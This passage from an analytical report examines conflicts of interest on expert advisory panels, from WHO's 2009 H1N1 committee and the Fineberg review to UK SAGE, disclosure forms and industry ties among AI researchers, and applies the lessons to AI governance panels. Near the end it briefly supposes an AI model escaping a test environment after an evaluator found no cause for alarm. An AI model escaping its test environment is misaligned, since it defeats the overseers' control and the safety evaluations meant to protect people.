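The committee members' names mattered because their advice had financial consequences. Several European governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) calls these "sleeping contracts". JP Morgan estimated that vaccine makers would earn $7–10 billion in profit from H1N1 vaccines in 2009.

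### The accusations of June 2010

Press criticism of WHO's response began in July 2009 and included the charge that WHO was rushing towards Phase 6 to help the industry. WHO did not answer that charge until 3 December. That month Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist, tabled a motion entitled "Faked pandemics" in the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The assembly asked Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, to investigate. He and the *BMJ* presented their findings together in Paris on 4 June 2010.

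Flynn found "grave shortcomings" in the transparency of WHO's decisions and described the cost of the response. France, for example, had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, cancelled 50 million, and vaccinated 5.7 million people by March 2010. He did not show that any company had influenced WHO. He wrote that research on the question depended entirely on investigative journalism because WHO would not release names or interests. The assembly later adopted his conclusions in a resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (PACE, 2010), which called on health authorities to publish experts' declarations "without exception" and to keep everyone with a conflict out of sensitive decisions. In *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, the *BMJ*'s editor, Godlee (2010), recommended much the same, with industry-linked experts consulted only where no independent ones could be found.

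Much of the vaccine buying in 2009 began before WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, although some agreements did depend on the move to Phase 6. Cohen and Carter wrote that the declaration triggered the vaccine contracts. Butler replied that Britain, France, Canada and several other countries had placed large orders weeks earlier, and that the United States had ordered $649 million of vaccine antigen on 22 May. Cohen and Carter conceded the point. The official British timeline in Hine's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010) also supports Butler, listing the government's agreements to secure up to 90 million doses under 15 May.

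Butler went further and concluded that the Emergency Committee could not have influenced those early orders at all. That seems too strong, because WHO had declared an international emergency on 25 April on the committee's advice, and governments placing orders in May knew this.

The critics also suspected WHO of redefining "pandemic" to suit the industry. Until early May 2009, a page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase a month before declaring a pandemic that turned out to be mild for most people. It explained that the phrase had never been part of the formal definition, which depended on spread. Chan added that WHO had finalised its current plan in February 2009, before anyone knew of the new virus. Her explanation is plausible, but WHO changed the page without notice during the outbreak, while refusing to name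 its advisers.

### The declared interests

Chan declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010, and WHO published the committee members' names and interests the same day. Five members and the adviser had declared at least one interest. The details below come from WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*.

| Expert | Declared interest | Sum published |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Cox, US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Her research unit received money from the international federation of drug manufacturers | None |
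| Arnold Monto, University of Michigan | Current and past consultancies for GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi; a grant to his unit from Sanofi Pasteur for a trial of influenza vaccines | Under $10,000 for each consultancy; none for the grant |
| Claude Thibeault, aviation medicine consultant | Medical adviser to the International Air Transport Association since 2004 | None |
| John Wood, UK National Institute for Biological Standards and Control | His unit did contract research for Sanofi Pasteur, CSL, Novartis, Powdermed and the manufacturers' federation | None |
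| Maria Zambon, UK Health Protection Agency | Vaccine makers, including Sanofi, Novartis, CSL, Baxter and GSK, paid for contract work in her laboratory | None |
| Neil Ferguson, Imperial College London (adviser) | Consultancies for Roche, Novartis and GSK Biologicals, ending in 2007 | Under $7,000 in 2007 |

Most of these interests were less scandalous than the headlines had suggested. Those of Cox, Wood and Zambon were institutional, and the Health Protection Agency told the trade publication Scrip that neither Wood nor Zambon gained personally from the agency's work with drug companies. In *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010), Ferguson said he had given up consulting two years before the pandemic, partly because it is easier to advise public bodies without company ties.

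The list is weakest on sums, with only upper limits for personal fees and no amounts for the laboratories' contracts. WHO gave a limit for each of Monto's consultancies but no total. Cohen and Carter also found, in GSK's published figures, that the company had paid him $3,000 in speaker's fees during 2009, when the committee was sitting. WHO's summary lists his consultancies for GSK but not speaker's fees. Scrip asked Monto for comment, but he was unavailable.

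WHO also corrected the published list. Sukkar's copy from August 2010 lists Roche and GSK as Ferguson's former clients. WHO's current version adds Novartis, with a note that WHO revised the entry after he sent further information. WHO spokesman Gregory Hartl told Scrip the system was "honour-based", so it depends on what people remember to declare.

Almost everyone searched the list of declared interests for drug companies, so they paid little attention to Thibeault's retainer from an airline association. Of the six declared interests, that retainer was the most directly connected to the committee's formal recommendations. From April 2009 into 2010, the committee advised countries not to close their borders or restrict international travel. Nothing suggests that Thibeault steered that advice. The regulations themselves aim to avoid needless interference with travel, WHO had concluded by 27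 April that containing the virus was not feasible, and it had deliberately recruited aviation expertise. Still, an organiser who asks only about the industry in the news will miss interests of this kind.

WHO said in a single sentence that none of the six had a conflict of interest that called for partial or total exclusion. It did not explain how it had reached that view for any of them.

### How good were WHO's reasons?

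WHO gave three main reasons for what it had done, and each has something to it.

One defence of keeping the 2009 committee's membership secret was that it protected members from lobbying. Chan (2010) wrote in *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* that the members had welcomed the secrecy. Mackenzie, who had served with WHO during the 2003 SARS outbreak and remembered the pressure on experts from drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments, thought anonymity "absolutely essential". But it gave weak protection, because WHO had to draw the members from a roster of about 160 experts. Cohen and Carter identified some fifteen with influenza expertise, emailed them, and had confirmed three members by June 2010, and a vaccine company could have done the same.

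Secrecy also harmed experts on another panel. WHO names the members of its separate advisory group on vaccines. The group's chair, David Salisbury, told Cohen and Carter that journalists had subjected his members to "unfair personal abuse" because people wrongly assumed the group had advised on the pandemic declaration.

WHO also argued that the pool of experts was small. Ferguson said it would be difficult, "almost by definition", to find a true expert on influenza vaccines and antivirals who had never worked with a drug company. He is probably right about that specialism, but ten of the fifteen members declared no relevant interests. Several of those ten covered other fields, such as infection control. But one was Masato Tashiro, who ran the viral diseases department of Japan's infectious disease institute and said that, as a government official, he could have no conflicts involving private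 companies. The small pool may explain why WHO appointed people with ties, but it doesn't justify withholding those ties from the public.

Ferguson also said that the committee never advised on drugs or vaccines, so the members' commercial interests weren't relevant. The temporary recommendations that WHO issued on the committee's advice support this, since they cover surveillance, borders and sick travellers. He added that members with current interests should have stepped out if the committee had needed to discuss a particular product. But the committee advised on the pandemic phase, and some contracts depended on Phase 6. A conflict of interest can therefore arise from the consequences of a decision as well as from the subject under discussion. The EU's AI panel could face the same problem, because an alert about one developer's model could benefit a rival that the panel never discusses.

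### What the Fineberg review found

Chan had proposed an outside review in January 2010. Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the review committee, and WHO published its final report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies*, in 2011. The committee had free access to internal documents and signed non-disclosure agreements to see confidential legal papers. It heard from both officials and critics, and its witnesses included Godlee, Flynn and several drug companies.

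The review found "no evidence of attempted or actual influence by commercial interests" on the advice WHO received or the decisions it made. The timing supports this finding, since members who wanted to help vaccine makers would have wanted Phase 6 declared early, and WHO declared it late. Mackenzie recalled that several countries had pleaded with WHO at its annual assembly in May 2009 not to move to Phase 6 without good evidence of sustained spread in more countries. When the reviewers emailed the Emergency Committee's members, some replied that the declaration had come too late, and none said it had come too soon. The alarm was also reasonable given what people knew then. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died.

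Interviews and documents can reveal a company pressuring an adviser, but they will rarely show a sincere expert giving slightly too much weight to a concern that benefits a client. Only eight of the fifteen members and the adviser answered the email. The finding is strong evidence against the conspiracy newspapers had hinted at, but weaker evidence against slight, unconscious bias.

Fineberg's committee attributed WHO's conduct to the public health ethos of preventing disease when in doubt. That may be the best explanation, but such an ethos is an intellectual interest that no disclosure form would have picked up. Flynn's report quotes what Fineberg wrote in 1978, after an earlier swine flu scare, about the tendency of expert panels to "group think" and over-selling, which he traced to long intimacy within "the influenza fraternity". By 2009, influenza experts had spent a decade preparing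 for a far deadlier bird flu. Adding a sceptic from a neighbouring field might have improved the advice more than removing the person with a $7,000 consultancy.

The review was much more critical of WHO's handling of conflicts of interest. It found that WHO lacked "a sufficiently robust, systematic and open set of procedures" for disclosing, recognising and managing them, and had not dealt promptly with the Emergency Committee's potential conflicts. It concluded that WHO should have named the members from the outset, but accepted that naming them later would have looked like giving in. Five of the nine members who replied wanted names published. This seems inconsistent with Chan's claim that members had welcomed secrecy, although some may have changed their minds after a year of bad press.

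The review found no sign that interests had changed the decision to declare a pandemic, but it found ample reason why WHO could not defend that decision. Even when every panel member is honest, an organiser needs evidence that will convince people who have no reason to trust it. In the spring of 2010, WHO could show the virological criteria, but not the members' names or interests, a published standard for disqualifying members, or its reasons for keeping the six who had declared interests. Chan insisted that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second". The review eventually supported her, but for a year the public had only her word for it.

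### Recommendation 6

The review's sixth recommendation covers the appointment and management of Emergency Committees. It is the part most useful to anyone setting up a panel, and it asks WHO for the following:

- a range of expertise suited to each event, which for influenza would include risk communication and people skilled in systematic reviews of research;
- an invitation to every member for every major deliberation;
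- publication of each member's identity, background, experience and relationships when WHO proposes the appointment, with a chance for the public to comment during a probationary period;
- clear standards for when a conflict of interest disqualifies someone, and clear procedures for making exceptions to obtain expertise or balance;
- a designated ethics officer.

On 29 April 2009, as WHO was moving from Phase 4 to Phase 5, Director-General Margaret Chan replaced a scheduled meeting of the full committee with a call to only the chair, vice-chair and rapporteur. This was a lapse, since one person's interest weighs far more among three people than among sixteen. Small editorial or steering groups on AI panels deserve the same scrutiny as the full panel.

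The review accepted that a Director-General needs candid advice in private, and did not ask WHO to open the meetings. It argued that private deliberation "heightens the burden of transparency on standards for appointment". This seems the right trade-off, because outsiders who cannot watch the discussion need to know who took part and on what terms.

The recommendation also allows exceptions, which the Council of Europe's resolution does not, but it isn't lenient. Before the review was published, Fineberg told the *BMJ* that disclosure may be enough for a journal article, but "revealing is not enough" when an expert's judgement is meant to influence policy.

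### Who reviewed the reviewers

Critics questioned the review before it had properly started. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of its 29 members, including Mackenzie, the Emergency Committee's chair, were on the roster of experts from which WHO had drawn that committee. Flynn was "very concerned" that people would be reviewing their own actions.

The final report thanks four members who "had to resign" during the work but gives no reasons. Two of them, Mackenzie and the aviation doctor Anthony Evans, had sat on the Emergency Committee. Both were also interviewed for the review, a much more suitable role for them than membership. Several of those who stayed had led their own countries' responses to H1N1, including in China, Bangladesh, India and Samoa. The review was assessing WHO, not individual countries, but officials who had acted on WHO's advice had some stake in finding it sound.

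The report did publish its members' interests. One had received under $10,000 for lectures at meetings funded by drug companies, mainly GSK. Another's university had a contract with WHO worth under $15,000. Below these entries is the sentence WHO had used to clear the H1N1 advisers, copied so exactly that it gives the two reviewers clearance to serve on "the Emergency Committee", on which neither sat. This was probably a clerical slip, but it also suggests that the sentence was boilerplate and not the explanation readers needed of why these interests were acceptable.

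### What WHO changed

WHO has adopted much of Recommendation 6. WHO's *COVID-19 IHR Emergency Committee* listed the members while the committee was still meeting, which WHO had refused to do in 2009. WHO's *International health regulations and emergency committees* states that WHO generally publishes members' names, job titles and any other information that could point to a conflict of interest. According to its 2023 slides on how the committees operate, WHO also assesses conflicts for each meeting, which is sensible because a committee may sit for years while its members change jobs.

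An ethics officer now takes part as well. At the fifteenth meeting on COVID-19, according to WHO (2023), the officer reminded members and advisers of their duty to disclose to WHO any personal, professional, financial, intellectual or commercial interest that might create a conflict. This list is broader than anything the UN resolution on the AI panel specifies. WHO then reported that it had identified no conflicts among those attending. The statement leaves out what anyone had declared, so in this respect it is less informative than the list of August 2010.

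Under the WHO (2020) form, a significant interest can lead to full participation with public disclosure, exclusion from the part of the meeting and the decision that the interest affects, or exclusion from the whole meeting. WHO promises to publish a summary of the declarations and of what it did about them, but its staff still judge which interests are significant.

WHO committees differ in how they disclose members' interests. *Poliovirus IHR Emergency Committee* has a section listing the declared interests of current and former members, including one member's post as chair of a regional polio eradication commission. *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* lists everyone's names and posts but has no such section. Readers can see that one adviser works for the International Vaccine Institute and one member leads a coalition's programme on access to medicines, but not whether WHO considered either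 post relevant or whether nobody on the committee had anything to declare. If nobody did, a line saying "no interests declared" would make that clear.

### Britain's advisers in 2020

In early 2020, the British government withheld the names of its COVID-19 advisers while WHO was naming its own. The advisers sat on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together outside scientists and officials during a crisis. SAGE had also advised on H1N1, and Hine's review of that pandemic listed the members of the scientific groups in an annex.

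Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and the chair of SAGE, wrote to a parliamentary committee in April that the policy followed security advice and protected members from lobbying and other unwanted influence. WHO had made the same argument in 2009, and the Fineberg review had considered it but favored publication.

Later that month *The Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. Downing Street replied that he was not a member and had listened to understand the scientific debate. Secrecy may have kept lobbyists away from the scientists, but it had also kept the public from knowing that a political adviser was in the meetings. The government published a list of participants' names and institutions in early May, but a register of their interests followed only later in the pandemic.

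In September 2020, *The Daily Telegraph* reported that Vallance, who had run research and development at GSK until 2018, still held a deferred bonus of GSK shares worth about £600,000. The government had by then agreed to buy a COVID-19 vaccine that GSK was developing with Sanofi. It said that it had taken appropriate steps to manage his interests when he was appointed, and that ministers made the commercial decisions on buying vaccines without his input. The newspaper did not show that the shares had affected his advice.

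The answer may well have been accurate, but it covered only part of Vallance's work. He also chaired an expert panel that advised the government on vaccines, and scientific advice about which vaccines look promising comes before any contract. The safeguard at the UK's Alignment Project has the same gap. A recusal statement needs to cover scientific advice as well as purchasing decisions.

Selling might not have been possible, because holders of deferred shares usually cannot sell them before a set date. That left recusal and disclosure, and the government had used only recusal. When it appointed Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce in 2023, it published what he had agreed to do about his investments.

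## Deciding which interests an expert must declare

A declaration form that covered only current jobs and tradable shares would have missed Patrick Vallance's deferred bonus from GSK. Organisers can manage only the ties they know about, so the form's wording affects which conflicts they can identify. Health bodies have worked on that wording for years, and an AI panel can borrow most of it.

### What health bodies ask

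WHO gives its experts a form that covers them, their partners and their children. Experts list any job or consultancy from the past four years with a company or organisation that has an interest in the subject, and any research support to them or their research unit. Support in kind, such as equipment or paid travel, counts if it is worth more than $1,000 in total. Current investments count if they are worth more than $5,000 in total. WHO also asks about patents and technical know-how that the panel's conclusions could make more or less valuable.

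If an expert declares an interest without giving its amount, WHO assumes the interest is significant. An expert who cannot give details, for example because of a confidentiality agreement, must still report that a conflict may exist, and WHO may then exclude them from the meeting. An AI panel will need the same rule, since developers often ask outside testers and consultants to sign confidentiality agreements.

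The WHO form has a separate question about expert testimony in the past three years. Cogliano treats testimony as the kind of consulting IARC most wanted to know about, and quotes an expert who saw no problem because "I'll get paid no matter which side wins." That is true in any single case, but lawyers are unlikely to rehire a witness who keeps helping the other side. Paid work for lawyers can also damage a panel afterwards. Critics of IARC's finding on the weedkiller glyphosate attacked Christopher Portier's work for people suing the maker, and he has defended that work.

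The EU's food safety agency, EFSA (2025), looks back a little further, asking experts to declare interests from the past five years. It also weighs each tie by how much of the expert's income depends on it, and counts a consultancy as employment if it brings in more than a quarter of a year's earnings. For research, experts state whether private money made up more than 25% of the relevant budget over the previous two years. The National Academies wanted organisers to measure an interest against the budget it supports, and EFSA's percentages are a workable way to do so.

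Britain's Food Standards Agency also asks experts to declare interests from the past five years by default, and older ones if they could be relevant. Its *Declaration of Interests Form* includes completed examples for two fictional advisers, which are more helpful than further definitions would be. One of them, Professor Smith, must declare her membership of a botanical garden because it campaigns against pesticides, but can leave out her local history museum. The example contains a mistake, as Smith's profile dates her book to 2023 and her form dates it to 2013. Real experts will make similar mistakes, so an error on a form isn't proof of concealment.

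The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, has already adapted WHO's form for AI. Its expert panel on AI in health used the ITU *Declaration of Interest*, which covers any activity in machine learning, AI or health over the previous five years. That definition is so broad that nearly every candidate has something to declare, and the officials reading the forms get little help in telling which ties matter.

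Health bodies also disagree about whether experts should declare future interests and opinions. WHO's definition of a conflict excludes interests that may arise later, while IARC, according to Cogliano, asks experts about jobs, consulting and research support they expect. IARC (2019) also asks about public statements and positions on the subject of the meeting.

| Body | Past ties | Investments | Views and positions | Future ties |
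|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 4 years | Current, above $5,000 in total | Testimony and positions, 3 years | Outside its definition of a conflict |
| IARC | 4 years | Current | Public statements and positions | Anticipated jobs, consulting and research support |
| EFSA | 5 years | Any stake in an affected company, unless the expert has no influence over it | No category of their own | Past and current ties only |
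| Food Standards Agency | 5 years, or longer if relevant | Shares, unless the expert has no influence over their management | Any published "clear opinion" that could prejudice the evidence | Pending applications for the agency's own research money |
| ITU | 5 years | Any, with no minimum | Testimony and offices held | Travel costs and other financial support for taking part in its work |

Five years seems a sensible period for AI experts' declarations to cover. It reaches back to 2021, when Anthropic was founded, and matches what the European Commission already asks of its AI panel, so experts who serve on several panels could reuse their answers.

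### Asking for facts about named companies

Cogliano compares two versions of a question about experts' conflicts of interest. In the speculative version, experts must judge whether their own or close colleagues' funding could be directly affected if the committee's work led to regulation. In the objective version, they list their financial interests, jobs, consulting and research support involving businesses whose operations or products expose people to the industrial chemicals 1,3-butadiene, ethylene oxide or vinyl chloride.

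To answer the speculative question, an expert has to predict whether regulation would follow, whether it would hurt the sponsor, and whether the sponsor would then cut the grant. Someone who thinks any of these unlikely can honestly answer no. If a journalist later finds the grant, nobody can say the answer was false. An expert can answer the objective question from memory or by checking old contracts. The answer also doesn't depend on experts' views of their own integrity, which Sah's research suggests are a poor guide.

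Vague questions about competing interests can miss many industry ties. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 227 publications whose authors had explicitly declared no competing interests, and found that 42% had industry ties that they could have disclosed. The most common tie was an earlier collaboration with a company, followed by funding; employment was fairly rare. Many of these authors probably didn't think that a past collaboration was a competing interest. They might well have answered correctly if asked whether they had ever worked on a project with Meta.

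AI research already has an objective disclosure question that advisory panels could copy. The checklist completed for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers funding, joint research, free computing or model access, present and past jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. It includes companies that only invest in AI, and authors must report ties even if they believe the ties did not affect the research. In an answer of a few lines, one author reported a job at the bank NatWest and another reported a Swiss public grant that had paid for about $70 of access to the models.

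An AI panel's list should start with the developers whose models it expects to assess, followed by their main rivals, investors, and suppliers of chips and cloud computing. It should also include companies that sell testing and security, because a panel that recommends more testing creates business for testers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), written at the research organisation RAND with staff from security companies, has a good example of how to disclose this kind of interest. It states that two founders of a company called Irregular hold equity in it, and lists the recommendations that could expand the market for Irregular's services, including new auditing protocols for AI companies. It does the same for a second company, Watertight AI.

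Explaining which conclusions could help a company requires some speculation. This works in that statement because the facts about ownership come first, so readers who disagree with the explanation still have the facts. A panel could likewise ask experts to state what they own, then explain which conclusions could help the company.

No list of interests will catch everything. Few organisers, for example, would have thought to name the airline association that paid one of WHO's influenza advisers in 2009. WHO therefore also uses its form to ask experts whether anything else about their background or circumstances might seem to threaten their objectivity. The question is speculative, but it does no harm as an addition to the list.

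### Shares, computing time and donors

People who work for AI developers often receive much of their pay as equity (shares or rights to them). The equity usually *vests* over several years, meaning the employee comes to own it in stages. A question about jobs held in the past five years would miss someone who left a developer in 2019, but that person might still hold vested shares worth far more than any consulting fee. So a question about equity should have no look-back period. It should also cover unvested equity, promised grants and options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. WHO's $5,000 minimum is hard to apply to shares in a private company, which have no daily price, so it would be simpler to have experts declare any holding.

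The form should also ask whether an equity holder has promised the company anything, including not to criticise it. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change the documents, and the company later released former employees from the agreements. A panel member bound by such an agreement would have found it difficult to criticise OpenAI, even if they never thought about the share price.

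Investment funds need their own rule. WHO exempts holdings from declaration only if they are both broadly diversified and outside the expert's control, while EFSA exempts any holding the expert has no influence over. WHO's rule is better for AI. It would exempt ordinary pensions but still require experts to declare a passive stake in a venture fund full of AI start-ups, which EFSA's rule would exempt.

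Many academics get no money from developers but do get computing time or API credits, which pay for use of a company's models. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits. WHO counts support in kind only when it is worth *more* than $1,000 in total, so an expert whose only support was one full award would have nothing to declare. That may be reasonable for a single award, but early access to an unreleased model has no price and can make a researcher's career, and the company can refuse it next time. The declaration form should ask about access whatever its value.

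Evaluation contracts are a closer tie. Developers bring in outside groups to test models before release, and a panel may then have to judge whether that testing was good enough. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has said that it took no payment from developers for its evaluations but used free access and credits from them. Asking only about fees would miss this kind of relationship. Experts should state who paid for each evaluation, what access the developer gave, and whether the developer could block or delay publication.

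An expert's ties to foundations and donors with stakes in AI companies are the hardest to trace. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz among the others. Both have also been major donors to AI safety research. Their investments don't mean that their grants came with instructions, and many of the people they fund criticise AI companies, including Anthropic. But a researcher whose whole salary comes from such a donor has an indirect interest in a developer, perhaps without knowing it.

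The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory checked the declarations of 211 EFSA experts for *Recruitment errors* (2017). It counted a post at an organisation as an indirect financial conflict if the organisation got more than 20% of its funding from regulated companies. An AI panel could use the same threshold and ask experts to name every funder that provides more than 20% of their salary or their unit's budget. The organiser should then find out what each funder owns. The Food Standards Agency doesn't expect its advisers to search out links that they might reasonably not know about, and a panel's staff can look up a foundation once and use the answer for every candidate.

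### How common industry ties are among AI researchers

The best recent figures come from *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), which examined 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Of these papers, 27.65% had at least one author with an industry affiliation, and the share was more than a third in 2024. It was highest at the leading conferences and lowest at workshops. Only 2.68% of all the papers came entirely from industry, so most of the ties were collaborations with academics. The field's main association did not require authors to declare their conflicts, although the same people had to do so when they published in journals.

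Direct funding looks rarer. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% thanked a large technology company for funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The researchers call these figures a lower bound because they miss funding that authors didn't acknowledge. The data end just as ChatGPT appeared and exclude NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences. Earlier work on a narrower field produced the often quoted figure that 59% of papers on AI ethics in top journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies.

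These numbers can't tell us what share of *researchers* have ties. Bosten and Kleinberg's study counts a paper with one Google employee and nine academics as an industry paper, which overstates how many people have ties. Neither study counts shareholdings, consulting or most free computing, which understates the number. Still, about two thirds of the language papers had no industry author even in 2024, so organisers who want experts without a company job have plenty to choose from.

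Organisers may have to look beyond the most famous names. Gnewuch and colleagues found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Companies may fund better work, or they may have more computing power and publicity. Either way, an organiser who ranks candidates by citations will tend to pick people with industry ties.

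### Payments that come after the panel

Most declaration forms cover the past, but a company can also reward an adviser later. The journalist Charles Piller investigated such payments for Science in 2018. He searched a federal database of drug company payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016 for 107 physicians who had voted on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014 as outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After their service, 40 of the 107 received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the maker of a drug they had reviewed or from its competitors. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven received more than $1 million.

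The cardiologist Jonathan Halperin, for example, voted in 2010 to approve Brilinta, an anti-clotting drug from AstraZeneca. Between 2013 and 2016, AstraZeneca and companies with similar drugs paid or reimbursed him more than $200,000, and AstraZeneca also declared nearly $2 million in research payments tied to him. Halperin said that the research money went to Duke University for a study whose data monitoring committee he chaired, and that no expectation of payment influenced his recommendation. He agreed that the prospect of rewards could lead people to act against the public interest. AstraZeneca said it was not aware of any effort to support advisers after their service, beyond the routine involvement of experts in trials and panels.

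Piller's figures do not show that anyone sold a vote. All 28 drugs won approval, and he did not compare what advisers earned after voting for a drug with what they earned after voting against one. Companies and the FDA also want the same leading specialists, so many of these payments would probably have followed an honest vote. But more than a third of the advisers received substantial sums, and an experienced specialist would have known that paid work was available to people on good terms with the industry, so the incentive existed at the time of the vote even if nobody mentioned it.

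The FDA told *Science* that panel members must disclose any prospective employer, but not payments they expect. The European Medicines Agency, which is otherwise stricter, had no policy on payments after service. IARC's policy is that working group members should refrain from consulting and other paid activities related to the substances under review until it publishes the full volume, which it aims to do about nine months after the meeting. According to Halperin, some medical organisations also ask people who write treatment guidelines to avoid financial ties with affected companies for a period afterwards.

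AI panels have more reason to worry about members' future jobs than drug panels did, because a developer can offer a panel member a new career with equity, not just a speaking fee. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that found former policymakers who went on to advise or work for major AI companies. The British parliamentary committee that objected to Matt Clifford's role with Anthropic was worried that it overlapped with another job, but a gap of a few weeks between the two would hardly have removed the concern.

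A long ban on industry work would deter some good candidates, especially younger academics who may want to move into industry. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, told *Science* that a ban on future payments would have "thorny aspects" but was worth discussing. A less restrictive arrangement has three parts. Candidates declare job talks, pending grant applications and offers of shares before they join. Members take no paid work from the listed companies until the panel has published, and for perhaps a year afterwards. For two or three years after that, they report any new tie, and the organiser publishes it. Members could still take industry jobs during the reporting period, but companies would know that the public could see whom they hired.

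### Convictions and careers

Bero and Grundy do not count convictions as conflicts of interest. They open with a 2005 Scottish court case between a smoker and Imperial Tobacco, in which the judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid experts, who had spent their careers on the subject. Bero and Grundy fear that counting convictions as conflicts would make the people who know most about a harm the easiest to remove.

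They would still take convictions into account. Candidates for a panel would write a short statement about their background, their views and how these might affect their work. The organiser would check which perspectives were missing or over-represented, choose members accordingly, and publish a summary with the results. They also accept that close personal relationships are conflicts of interest even when no money is involved, because people can be expected to help their friends and students.

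In 2010 Gordon Guyatt, a Canadian physician who helped to found evidence-based medicine, and his colleagues proposed rules in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that gave intellectual and financial conflicts equal weight. The rules were for a set of guidelines on treating blood clots. They defined an intellectual conflict as academic work that could attach someone to a point of view strongly enough to affect their judgement of a specific recommendation. The main example is having written the study on which the recommendation rests. Experts with a conflict could contribute their knowledge but would not help to decide the recommendation concerned, and a methodologist without important conflicts would lead each chapter.

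Some British and international bodies also treat opinions as interests to declare and assess. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of the clinical guidelines of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a "personal non-pecuniary interest" includes having a clear, publicly stated opinion on the matter under review or holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in that matter. WHO staff must assess any relevant public position that an expert declares or that the staff know about.

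The evidence favours Bero and Grundy on the danger of money, which researchers have studied far more than other interests. *Understanding "interests"*, a paper on the history of the idea, cites growing evidence that non-financial conflicts also cause problems, but acknowledges that there is less research on them. Guyatt usefully ties the conflict to a particular recommendation, because nearly every expert has convictions but only a few have written the study that the panel is about to grade.

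IARC's 2019 rule on members' own studies applies the same logic less strictly. Most members of its working groups have published on the substance under review, and IARC wants them there. But people not associated with a study must write or review its summary and lead the discussion of it, first in the subgroup and then before the whole group. The study's author can still answer questions and take part in the final evaluation.

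This rule would suit an AI panel well. The inventor of a test for deception in AI models knows its weaknesses better than anyone but probably shouldn't write the paragraph on how reliable it is. The rule also avoids the difficulty of recusal on a panel that drafts by consensus over many months, since it only affects who writes one passage and everyone can stay in the discussion.

The opposite danger is that an organiser picks experts *because* of their convictions. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher said that the FDA had cancelled nearly all its regular committee meetings under the current administration and convened ad hoc panels with apparent intellectual conflicts around the administration's "pet topics". Requiring experts to declare their opinions would not prevent this, but it would make it easier to see.

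### Peter Daszak and the origin of COVID-19

Peter Daszak, a zoologist, led EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied how viruses pass from animals to people. Under a US government grant, it had passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. In February 2020 he and 26 other scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin of COVID-19, and declared no competing interests. Emails later obtained by the campaign group US Right to Know showed that he had drafted the statement. He then joined the international team that WHO sent to Wuhan in early 2021, and also led a task force on the virus's origin for *The Lancet*'s COVID-19 commission.

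Critics objected that Daszak was helping to judge whether the virus could have come from a laboratory that his organisation had funded. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in March 2021 that an inquiry into coronaviruses in China should involve the people who know most about them, and that he was one. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published a longer disclosure, in which he stated that his only pay was his salary from EcoHealth Alliance and that neither he nor the organisation had received money from the Chinese state. He stepped back from the commission's work on the origin of the virus. In September the commission's chair, Jeffrey Sachs, disbanded the task force and told *The Wall Street Journal* that he was concerned about its links to EcoHealth Alliance.

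The WHO team had concluded in March 2021 that a laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely". Daszak was one of 34 experts on the joint team, half of them Chinese. His ties don't show that the conclusion was wrong. On the day the report was published, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation.

Bero and Grundy's distinction between money and conviction doesn't fit this case neatly. Daszak had an institutional interest in the research grant, working relationships with the scientists under scrutiny, a public position on the answer, and a reputation that would suffer if research he had supported turned out to have caused a pandemic. A form limited to income from companies would have missed all of this. WHO's form also covers public positions and possible effects on close professional colleagues, so the questions were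 available. It was harder to decide what role to give someone who answered yes to them. Daszak could have explained the Wuhan research to the team as a witness while others wrote the assessment of the laboratory.

An AI panel that investigates an incident could easily face the same problem. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment, and one of the best-qualified candidates for the panel runs an organisation that examined the model beforehand and found no cause for alarm. She may own no shares and have charged no fee. But the panel might find that her organisation missed the warning signs, and she shouldn't write that section of the report.

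### An expert who has called for a halt

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, was among the first to sign. Anyone organising an AI panel will meet candidates who have signed such letters, and some who have called for a halt with no end date.

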